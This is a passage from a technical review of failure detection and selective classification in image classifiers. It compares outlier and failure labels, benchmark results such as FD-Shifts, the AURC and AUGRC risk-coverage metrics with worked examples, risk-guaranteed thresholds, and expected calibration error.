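E detects outliers perfectly but accepts ten wrong answers and rejects twenty correct ones. F accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, but its outlier AUROC is not far above chance. Jaeger and colleagues object to the standard protocol because it measures outlier detection, while the aim of most papers that use it is to detect a classifier's failures.

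If every outlier belongs to a new class, the lower left cell is empty and the labels disagree only on misclassified inliers, but this can still change which score looks better. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compared the maximum softmax probability with the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The inliers came from 200 ImageNet classes, and the outliers were photographs of plants from iNaturalist. Energy separated inliers from outliers better than softmax did, but it was no better at separating correctly classified inliers from outliers. Its advantage came from scoring misclassified inliers closer to correctly classified ones, which makes it worse at catching failures.

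Under covariate shift, someone also has to decide how much blur makes an image an outlier. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry image of a dog as an inlier, since a classifier ought to recognise it. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) calls that unreasonable, since the blur may cause an error. The failure label avoids the dispute by marking each input according to whether the model gets it wrong. This is useful because shift and failure do not always coincide. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that outline organs and tumours, and found that they still did well on some scans from shifted sources and failed on several from the familiar source.

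### When the outlier label is the right one

Score E is the better choice when a task has no classifier, and therefore no failure label, or when novelty is worth flagging for its own sake. Anomaly detection is an example of the first case. A factory may have thousands of pictures of parts without defects and want an alarm for anything different. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, includes such a task, and only anomaly detectors can run on it because its training images have no class labels. In the second case, a wildlife survey may want to see every species missing from its list, and a hospital may want to know that a new scanner has come into use even if the classifier still works on its images.

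Li, Lu and colleagues consider it reasonable to ask whether an input is an outlier, but argue that the usual scores do not measure this. A low softmax probability means that the classifier does not strongly favour any known class, and a large feature distance means that the input has an unusual internal representation. Neither is the same as coming from a different source. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The opposite error occurs with ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, which are inliers but receive low confidence. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

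Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the same family of scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%, meaning that a threshold that kept 95% of inliers also let through most outliers. Detection improved slowly with model size. To estimate the best that any feature-based method could do, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both inliers and outliers, although real detectors are built without access to the outliers. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a hard outlier set.

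This criticism applies less to failure detection. The classifier may well get a photograph with several objects wrong, so low confidence is reasonable. The dog mistaken for a cat is a problem under either label.

Outlier exposure, a common remedy that trains the network to be unsure about a set of sample outliers, can make failures more frequent. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 by Li, Lu and colleagues, it improved detection on most new-class datasets but lowered accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. An outlier AUROC would miss this drop in accuracy because it measures only detection.

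### Counting outliers as failures

Jaeger and colleagues propose changing the protocol for new-class shift. They count outliers as failures, because the classifier has no correct answer to give, and remove misclassified inliers from the test set. Keeping these as inliers would reward a score for assigning high confidence to wrong predictions, while counting them as failures would shift the evaluation's focus away from the new classes. The score is then tested on how well it separates correctly classified inliers from outliers.

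Removing the misclassified inliers can change how well a method compares with others. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, the maximum softmax probability performs comparably to more recent methods once those inliers no longer affect the result.

A drawback of removing misclassified inliers is that the test set then depends on the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues use AURC, the error rate among accepted inputs averaged over all thresholds (lower is better), partly so that accuracy still counts. A classifier with more errors loses more inliers from the test, so outliers make up a larger share of the remaining inputs. But the penalty for those errors is small. With 70 inliers and 30 new-class outliers, a classifier that gets 60 inliers right leaves 30 failures among 90 inputs, or 33%. One that gets 50 right leaves 30 among 80, or 37.5%. The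 ten extra errors raise the failure rate by about four points, but would raise it by ten (from 40% to 50%) if misclassified inliers stayed in as failures. The modified test also can't show how well a score works on misclassified inliers, so it should be reported alongside a result on ordinary test data.

A simpler option is to keep every input in the test set and use the failure label for all of them. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) does this. Its goal is to accept correct predictions on ordinary and covariate-shifted images and reject all failures, including predictions on images from new classes. *OODBench* (2026) describes the field as gradually moving from detecting unseen classes to detecting failures. *TASTE* (2026) partly adopts this approach by distinguishing shifts that harm the classifier's task from benign ones.

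### Weighing two kinds of wrong acceptance

The plain failure label counts an accepted outlier and an accepted misclassified inlier as equally bad. Xia and Bouganis let the operator choose the relative weight of these two errors. A correct prediction has a loss of 0, an accepted misclassified inlier has a loss of β, and an accepted outlier has a loss of 1 − β, with β between 0 and 1. The risk is the average loss over the accepted inputs.

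Suppose score G accepts 60 correct predictions, 8 misclassified inliers and 4 outliers, while score H accepts 60, 2 and 10.

| β | Risk with G | Risk with H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

G is better when outliers are penalised more heavily than ordinary errors, and H is better when they are penalised less. The proportion of outliers matters too. If outliers were half as common, G would accept 2 and H would accept 5. At β = 0.5, the two would no longer tie, because H's risk would be 0.052 and G's 0.071. Operators can choose β, but they seldom know how many outliers to expect. Xia and Bouganis found in experiments that the relative performance of methods changed with β, the proportion of outliers and the source of the outliers.

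They also designed a score for the joint task, called SIRC, which combines the softmax confidence with a measure taken from the network's features. While that measure is in its normal range, SIRC orders predictions almost as softmax does, so it can still catch misclassified inliers. When the measure falls about three standard deviations below its average for inliers, the confidence starts to drop sharply. SIRC consistently matched or beat the softmax baseline across their outlier datasets, which the existing outlier detectors did not.

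*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also lets the user set a separate penalty for failing to reject an outlier. But the best rule depends on outliers that nobody has seen. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm that learns only from inliers can reliably find a nearly optimal rule. Its own method also learns from an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers, such as a deployed system might collect.

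One of the metrics that Li, Sha and colleagues introduce for their two-threshold system is a version of AURC. It uses the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, which here means the share of inliers accepted. Adding a second score can never worsen this AURC, because the system can always set that score's threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so only the size of any improvement is informative. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax lowered AURC (times 1,000) from 241 to 226 with near outliers and from 98 to 77 with far ones.

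They also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds on one set of outliers and applying them to another. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall (higher is better). Softmax alone scored 24.4, an outlier score called ReAct scored 24.9, and the two together scored 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the test data itself, the two together would have scored 31.9, so better thresholds would have helped more than adding the second score did.

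### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark in 2022 and found that no other method beat softmax across a realistic range of conditions. The benchmark has six main datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), animals photographed by camera traps, tissue slides from several hospitals, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader categories. The shifts include 15 types of corruption at five intensities, unseen subtypes of known classes, and new classes, both similar to the training classes and unlike them. The thirteen confidence functions include softmax, entropy, the largest logit, ConfidNet and several versions of Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers tested most of them on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but tested the Mahalanobis distance only on the transformer.

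The softmax baselines, with or without dropout, were the best or close to the best on all ordinary test sets and covariate shifts. The CIFAR-100 results, given as AURC times 1,000, show this pattern.

| Test data | Softmax, convolutional | Largest logit, convolutional | Softmax, transformer | Mahalanobis, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
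| Unseen subtypes | 230 | 233 | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, SVHN | 533 | 544 | 456 | 470 |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 | 255 | 222 |

Only scores for the same network in the same row are comparable. SVHN, for example, adds about 26,000 outliers to 9,000 CIFAR-100 test images, so even a perfect ranking would have a high AURC.

The largest logit is clearly worse than softmax on ordinary images and clearly better when the new classes come from Tiny ImageNet. It is slightly worse than softmax on the other two new-class sets, so a good result on Tiny ImageNet alone doesn't show that it handles new classes well in general, even within one dataset. The Mahalanobis distance has its worst result on unseen subtypes, where its AURC is more than twice that of softmax. This is probably because an unfamiliar subtype lies far from the training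 features even when the classifier names its class correctly, so the distance rejects correct answers, much as score E does.

A smaller recent experiment also found feature distance weak on ordinary data. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested how well different scores detected one CIFAR-10 classifier's errors. Softmax had an AUROC_f of 0.923, and distance to the centre of the predicted class had 0.822. Combining that distance with softmax and entropy gave 0.881, worse than softmax alone. The experiment used one training run, a deliberately simple distance and no shifted data.

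### What later benchmarks find

FD-Shifts covers few of today's outlier detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods with the standard outlier label and found that none was consistently best. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of them. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to similar training images in feature space, and ASH removes many of the activations in a late layer before computing its score.

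| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Specialised scores can beat softmax by a wide margin at the task they were built for. ASH beats softmax by more than ten points on far ImageNet outliers, but trails it by more than twelve in both CIFAR-10 columns.

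The same benchmark has a harder setting, called full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted and restyled images to the inliers, so a detector loses points for flagging a shifted image of a known class. This protects correct predictions on shifted images, but it also requires the detector to accept shifted images that the classifier gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that all current approaches struggled in this setting. Results were still poor in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), where all the inliers are covariate-shifted and the outliers are new classes from the original ImageNet. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 50% and 69%, and the paper's own method reached about 80%.

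Li, Sha and colleagues provide the closest recent check on the FD-Shifts result, because they count misclassified inliers as failures alongside the outliers. With an ImageNet transformer and near outliers, softmax had the lowest AURC of any single score, at 241, against 252 for the Mahalanobis distance and 303 for the largest logit. With far outliers, one other score had a lower AURC than softmax (93 against 98). On CIFAR-100, SIRC was slightly better than softmax with near outliers (198 against 203), and ReAct was clearly better than softmax with far outliers (336 against 368).

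## Selective classification: risk-coverage curves and their areas

A risk-coverage curve plots a selective classifier's selective risk against its coverage at every threshold. AURC, used in several of the comparisons above, is the area under this curve. AUGRC is the area under a similar curve, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs instead of the number accepted. AURC and AUGRC can therefore rank two systems differently.

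### Building the curve

To draw the curve, we sort the predictions from most to least confident. We calculate the error rate when the system accepts only the first prediction, then the first two, and so on until it accepts them all. The table shows these error rates for score C, which has errors in places 1 and 10, and score D, which has errors in places 5 and 6.

| Coverage | Selective risk, C | Selective risk, D | Generalized risk, C | Generalized risk, D |
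|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Selective risk can fall as coverage grows, because each new correct answer lowers the error rate among accepted answers, but generalized risk can't, because an accepted error stays accepted. With a real classifier and a reasonable score, selective risk mostly rises with coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots a CIFAR-100 classifier whose selective risk is about 6% when it answers half the images and 29% when it answers all of them.

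The two risks are useful to different people. Suppose a system sees 1,000 patients, answers 500 of the cases and gets 50 of those answers wrong. A patient who receives an answer faces a selective risk of 10%. The hospital has 50 silent failures among all 1,000 patients, a generalized risk of 5%. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for describing a system whose threshold is already fixed, and generalized risk for averaging over thresholds when none has been chosen yet.

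### Choosing one point on the curve

A deployed system uses one threshold, so its users need one point on the risk-coverage curve. The relevant number is the risk at a given coverage when reviewers' time is limited, and the coverage at a given risk when the limit is on errors.

The choice of point on the curve can favour either C or D. At a coverage of 0.5 they have the same risk. With a risk limit of 15%, C can answer nine cases and D only four. With a limit of 5%, D can answer four and C can't answer any. The differences can be large on real data too. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, at 60% coverage on ImageNet, softmax confidence gave an error rate of 10% and Monte Carlo dropout gave more than 20%.

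### Setting a threshold with a risk guarantee

A threshold chosen because it answers the most held-out cases within a risk limit may exceed that limit on new data. The error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by luck, and searching through many thresholds makes such luck more likely. For that reason, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) reject this procedure in *When should we trust the annotation?* They instead use selection with guaranteed risk, the algorithm from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The user supplies a risk limit and a small probability δ of exceeding it.

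1. Sort the held-out predictions by score and use the score in the middle as the first threshold.
2. Count the accepted predictions and the errors among them. From these, calculate an upper bound on the true risk, which is the risk at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ divided by the number of search steps.
3. If the bound is below the limit, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it.
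4. Repeat in the remaining half of the range until the search ends, after about log₂ m steps for m held-out predictions.

The bound can be much higher than the observed error rate. If a threshold accepts 100 cases without an error and δ is 0.05, a single test gives a bound of 3.0%. With 1,000 held-out predictions, the search takes ten steps, so each step gets a δ of 0.005 and the bound for the same 100 cases rises to 5.2%.

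The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so it works with any confidence function. The guarantee holds even for a poor score, but the bound may then be far above the limit. The search assumes that raising the threshold lowers the risk. Suppose 1,000 predictions follow the pattern of score C, with 100 errors ranked highest, then 800 correct predictions, then another 100 errors. At a coverage of 0.5, the risk is 20%. If the limit is 15%, the algorithm raises the threshold, which increases the risk, and never tries a coverage of 0.9, where the risk is 11%.

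The original experiment on CIFAR-10 used about 5,000 images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ = 0.001. Three of its six results are below.

| Risk limit | Reported bound | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The test risk stayed below the limit in all six cases, but the reported bounds look too tight for a δ of 0.001. In the first row, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of the held-out images, with 31 errors. For these counts, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence would have needed a stricter threshold and lower coverage.

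The guarantee also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. ConfidNet's 15% risk limit on CIFAR-100, for example, failed on heavily corrupted images. If the data change so that difficult cases get lower scores, the system rejects more of them, and the operator can see the coverage fall. But if the change produces errors with high scores, the risk rises unnoticed until someone checks the answers.

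One precaution is to set the threshold on data as unfamiliar as the data expected in use. Jürgens and colleagues identify molecules from mass spectra, using a benchmark whose test molecules differ structurally from the training molecules. They choose the threshold on one half of the test set and check it on the other. A threshold set on molecules similar to the training molecules would probably have been too lenient.

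An older alternative to a risk limit assigns costs to errors and rejections, but those costs are often hard to state.

### AURC and excess AURC

Geifman and colleagues define AURC as the mean of the selective risks at all n thresholds:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

Here Rₖ is the selective risk when the system accepts the k most confident predictions. The ten values in the table average 0.303 for C and 0.149 for D, so D's average is about half of C's, although both have an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC_f of 0.5. Score A, which ties all ten predictions, has an AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.2, so by this metric C is worse than a score with no information. A third of C's sum comes from the threshold that accepts only one prediction.

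Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes errors, because full coverage includes them. Score B, which ranks both errors last, gets (1/9 + 2/10) ÷ 10, or 0.031. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum, AURC*, to get the excess AURC:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC*

AURC* ≈ r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate

With 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the exact minimum AURC was 0.04802 and the approximation gave 0.04800. With only ten predictions, the approximation is poor (0.021 instead of 0.031), so the exact sum is better. With the exact sum, the excess AURC is 0.272 for C and 0.118 for D.

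Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to make results comparable across problems. A random score has an expected AURC of r, so its expected excess is about −(1 − r) · ln(1 − r). That is 0.179 for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.049 for one with 95%. An excess AURC of 0.049 is therefore fairly good for the first classifier but no better than random for the second.

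Dividing by the range between a perfect and a random score helps. Jürgens and colleagues report this as relative AURC:

relative AURC = (AURC − AURC*) ÷ (AURC of a random score − AURC*)

A perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1 on average. C gets 1.61 and D gets 0.70.

The normalization matters in their task because the model's top candidate molecule was wrong in about 87% of cases, so the raw AURC would mostly have reflected these errors. The relative AURC was 0.366 for the probability of the top candidate, 0.347 for the entropy over all the candidates, and 0.977 for Mahalanobis distance, which was hardly better than random rejection.

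The order of the methods changed when an answer counted as correct if the right molecule was among the top 20 candidates. The top candidate's probability then scored 0.498. A measure of how much the ranks of the top 20 varied between five separately trained networks scored 0.324, because it reflected the stability of the whole list, not just its first entry.

### AUGRC and its formula

AUGRC is the area under the generalized-risk curve. Traub and colleagues note that earlier work used this curve under the name "error-retention curve".

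For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC_f. Averaging over all coverages from 0 to 1 is the same as using the score of a randomly drawn prediction as the threshold. AUGRC is therefore the chance that one random prediction is wrong and scores above a second random prediction, with ties counting half. This can happen in two ways.

- The first prediction is wrong, the second is right, and the wrong one scores higher. The chance is (1 − acc) · acc · (1 − AUROC_f).
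- Both are wrong, and the first scores higher. The chance is (1 − acc)² · ½, because either is equally likely to score higher.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

Traub and colleagues, who derived the formula by integration, describe the AUGRC as the chance that two random predictions are both failures, or that one is a failure and has a higher confidence score than the other, which is correct. That chance is twice the AUGRC, because it doesn't matter which of the two predictions is drawn first.

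For C and D, the formula gives 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.2 + ½ · 0.04 = 0.10. Applying the trapezoid rule to the points in the table, starting from zero, gives the same result. Score A also gets 0.10, and B, which ranks the predictions perfectly, gets 0.02. The mean of the ten generalized risks would be 0.11 for C and D, so a paper with a small test set should state which rule it uses.

AUGRC is the share of all cases that become silent failures, averaged over coverage. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. If we rescale it so that a perfect confidence score gets 0 and a random one gets 1, as in relative AURC, accuracy cancels out and only 2 · (1 − AUROC_f) remains. So when each prediction is either right or wrong, AUGRC contains no information about ranking beyond AUROC_f, but it adds a rule for weighing ranking against accuracy.

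Comparing ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 requires such a rule, because ConfidNet ranks its predictions better but dropout makes fewer errors. Entering their accuracies and AUROC_f values in the formula gives the following.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC_f | Ranking term | Accuracy term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 0.733 | 0.889 | 0.0217 | 0.0356 | 0.0574 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.755 | 0.875 | 0.0231 | 0.0300 | 0.0531 |

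ConfidNet's better ranking prevents 1.4 silent failures per 1,000 cases, but its extra errors add 5.6, so dropout has about four fewer. Traub and colleagues measured almost the same values, 0.0575 and 0.0531. Dropout also does better on AURC, coming second among the thirteen confidence functions they compared, while ConfidNet came ninth. Anyone choosing by AUROC_f alone would have picked ConfidNet, which lets more errors through.

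### How much a confident error should count

AURC and AUGRC both penalize an error more when its confidence is higher, but AURC's penalty rises much more steeply with confidence. When n predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank t raises the selective risk by 1/t at threshold t, by 1/(t + 1) at the next threshold, and so on down to 1/n at the last. It raises the generalized risk by 1/n at each of those thresholds.

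*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for large datasets, AURC is an average of the errors, each weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with equal or lower confidence. The weight for AUGRC is G. The table doubles the AUGRC weight so that both weights average 1 over all predictions.

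| Share of predictions with lower confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.00 |

Traub and colleagues consider the steep rise a flaw. They set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds in selective classification. It should depend on both accuracy and ranking, and improve when either improves while the other stays the same. Its measure of ranking should reflect how many swaps separate the list from a perfect one, as AUROC_f does. It should work with any confidence function and any measure of error, such as the overlap score used for organ outlines in medical images. They judge AUGRC to be the only metric that meets all five.

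AURC fails the second and third requirements. Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten predictions right, and its score orders them R R R W W W R R R R from most to least confident. It has lower accuracy than C (0.7 against 0.8) and lower AUROC_f (0.43 against 0.5). Yet its AURC is better (0.259 against 0.303) because its three most confident predictions are all right. Its AUGRC is worse (0.165 against 0.10).

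An older metric, F1-AUC, fails the second requirement even for perfect rankings. Higher scores are meant to indicate better systems, but a flawless classifier scores about 0.61, while one with 56% accuracy and a perfect confidence ranking scores about 0.71.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends AURC's steep weights as sensible, because a system keeps its most confident predictions as it raises the threshold and rejects the doubtful ones early. But this reasoning also applies to AUGRC, in which an error in the most confident prediction counts at every threshold and an error in the least confident counts at only one. AURC gives high-confidence errors extra weight because it divides by the number of answers kept, so one error among ten answers is a higher error rate than one among a thousand.

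The extra weight is justified if the error rate among the answers matters equally at every coverage. This might be true for a company that sells only the answers it is sure of, because its customers never see the rejected cases. The extra weight is harder to justify for a hospital that would never run a system at 1% coverage, where a single error can dominate the curve.

The second and third requirements are also somewhat circular. They define good ranking by AUROC_f, so any metric that gives extra weight to the top of the list will fail them. AURC always improves when an error moves down past a correct prediction, which is also a reasonable criterion for better ranking. The toy examples show that AURC and AUROC_f disagree, but someone who cares most about confident errors could take C's poor AURC as a correct warning.

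Confidence scores can also rank the most confident predictions poorly. Geifman and colleagues followed the softmax confidence of a CIFAR-100 classifier during training and calculated the excess AURC separately for the 5,000 most confident and the 5,000 least confident images. It kept improving for the least confident images. For the most confident, it improved until roughly epoch 130 and then got worse, so the final network was one of the worst checkpoints at ranking those images.

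When the likely range of coverage is known, it is better to calculate the area over that range alone. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. Choosing the range makes the operator's preference explicit, whereas AURC gives more weight to low coverage, which the operator may not want.

### What changes on real benchmarks

Traub and colleagues tested how often the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters by ranking thirteen confidence functions with each metric on the six datasets of the FD-Shifts benchmark. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set and averaged each function's rank over them. The top three functions changed on five of the six datasets.

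This result probably overstates the practical difference. The paper also ranks the methods on the original test sets, where the same three lead under both metrics on the camera-trap animals, the tissue slides and CIFAR-100. On BREEDS, part of the change came from choosing some methods' settings separately for each metric. With identical settings, the same three methods lead there too. Some changes in rank also reflect tiny differences, such as the 0.00003 in AUGRC between fourth and seventh place on BREEDS. The rankings were stable in statistical tests, but very small differences can be significant when a test uses 500 resamples of one dataset as its sample.

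The clearest reversal is on CIFAR-10, where Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC_f than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an extra option to abstain and uses the value of that option as the uncertainty score. On the original test set, it ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues traced the difference to a few errors made with very high confidence. Just four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused the peaks in its selective-risk curve up to a coverage of about 0.27. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error ranked first by confidence adds about fourteen times as much to AURC as one ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. The researchers inspected the most confident errors of both methods and found that the images were ambiguous or mislabeled.

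This is the best practical argument against AURC. Labelling mistakes are likely to be concentrated among a good classifier's most confident "errors", which AURC weights most heavily. But this is a single case, and correcting the labels would be another remedy. If the labels were right, the same four errors would be the kind a safety reviewer most wants to find. When AURC and AUGRC give conflicting results, readers should inspect the most confident errors before deciding which metric to rely on.

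The main finding from FD-Shifts, that no method consistently beats the maximum softmax probability, also holds under AUGRC, although adding Monte Carlo dropout improves it in most settings.

### Ties and small test sets

The definition of AURC as a mean of n selective risks assumes that no two scores are equal. When scores tie, a program that only sorts them may leave the tied predictions in file order. Score A's AURC could then be anything from 0.031, if the errors come last, to 0.486, if they come first.

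Zhou and colleagues give a formula that accepts tied predictions together, as a real threshold would, and A then gets 0.2. Breaking ties at random and averaging over many repetitions also gives A 0.2, but the two methods can differ when only some predictions are tied, so papers should specify which they use. For AUGRC, applying the trapezoid rule to the distinct thresholds gives the same half credit for ties as AUROC_f.

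Ties are common. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic creates them among the most confident predictions, where AURC is most sensitive. A model that states its confidence in round numbers will also produce many. Histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, loses the order within each interval. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against it for selective classification because the choice among tied predictions is effectively random. The same paper also lists histogram binning among the methods that preserve order and so leave selective performance unchanged, but that is true only if binning keeps different scores different.

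On a small test set, one mislabelled case can decide an AURC comparison. With 100 predictions, an error on the most confident one adds 0.052 to AURC and about 0.01 to AUGRC.

AURC also depends on how one estimates the weights, and Zhou and colleagues study two estimators. The first reproduces the usual mean of selective risks, and its weights average exactly 1. The second replaces G in the weight −ln(1 − G) with a prediction's rank divided by n + 1, which always gives a smaller weight than the first. With ten predictions, the second estimator lowers C's AURC from 0.303 to 0.249 and D's from 0.149 to 0.139.

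Both estimators are biased in general, but both approach the true value as the test set grows. The choice between them hardly matters with thousands of test cases. It matters more when AURC is used as a training loss on small batches, one of the uses Zhou and colleagues have in mind. They also show that sorting the scores once is enough to calculate AURC, so there is little need for the simpler lower bound that earlier researchers used in training.

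### The gap to a perfect selector

An area doesn't show where on the curve a system loses performance, or why. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* therefore measures the gap between a perfect selector's accuracy and the accuracy actually achieved at each coverage. A perfect selector accepts all the correct predictions before any wrong one, so its accuracy is 1 up to a coverage equal to the classifier's overall accuracy. After that, it is the overall accuracy divided by the coverage. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

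C has a gap of 0.25 at a coverage of 0.4 and no gap at 0.9. D has no gap at 0.4 and a gap of 0.11 at 0.9. Unlike a single area, the gaps show the coverage at which each score would need to improve.

The paper attributes the gap to five causes:

- noise in the data that makes some labels impossible to predict
- a classifier too weak to find the best answer
- errors in ranking
- sampling error in a finite test set
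- practical problems, chiefly incomplete training and shifts in the data

The paper presents the sum of the five terms as an upper limit on the gap, but the gap can be larger. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to every question, and the probability that "yes" is right is 40% whatever the input. At a coverage of 0.4, a perfect selector would be 100% accurate and the classifier is 40% accurate, so the gap is 0.6. The paper's noise term is 0.4. Its ranking term is zero, and so is its term for the classifier's weakness, even though answering "no" would be better. In a large sample with no shift, the sum is therefore only 0.4. Measuring weakness as the classifier's shortfall from the best possible answer would add the missing 0.2. The list of causes is still useful for diagnosis.

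The experiments on CIFAR-100 compared ways of improving the confidence score on three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling made the confidence values match accuracy much better but left the excess AURC almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the excess AURC the most, since averaging can change the order of the predictions. Larger networks also had a smaller excess AURC, but part of that improvement may come from higher accuracy alone, because even a random score has a smaller excess AURC when the classifier is more accurate.

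To test whether ranking errors can still be fixed, the researchers also suggest training a second model to predict, for each input, whether the classifier will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score is missing usable information and a better ranking is possible. If it doesn't, either the ranking is close to the best available or the second model is too weak to find a better one.

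The researchers found that the gap grew as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and that it could also grow when tissue slides came from another hospital. A threshold chosen on the original data can then let through more errors, both because the classifier makes more of them and because its confidence scores separate them less well from correct answers.

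## Measuring calibration: expected calibration error and its estimators

AUROC_f, AURC and AUGRC use only the order of the scores, so score B gets the best value its accuracy allows on all three, even though it assigns 0.98 to two wrong predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, compares the scores' values with observed accuracy, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst groups the predictions.

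### Calibration of the top prediction and of the whole vector

Confidence in the top prediction is calibrated when, for every value c, a share c of the predictions with confidence c are correct:

P(correct | g(x) = c) = c

Calibration of the whole probability vector is stricter. Among inputs given the same vector, every class must occur at a rate equal to its predicted probability, including the classes the classifier did not pick.

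*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example of why the other classes matter. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. Of these patients, 50 have the benign tumour, 40 the aggressive cancer and 10 something else. The top prediction is perfectly calibrated, but the system has understated the risk of aggressive cancer by a factor of four. A compromise is to check each class separately, which would also reveal the problem here.

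Most papers measure calibration only for the top prediction, because calibration of the whole vector of class probabilities is much harder to test. Dividing a single score into ten intervals gives ten groups of predictions, but dividing each of ten class probabilities the same way gives more than 90,000 possible groups, most of which would be empty. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes smoothing methods that avoid such groups, but notes that their best settings for a finite test set are unknown. From here on, ECE refers to the calibration error of the top prediction.

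### Calculating ECE bin by bin

The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins. The most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width.
2. For each bin, calculate the average confidence and the accuracy of the predictions in it.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

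ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

With score A, all ten predictions fall in one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8. Score A therefore has an ECE of 0, although it does not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

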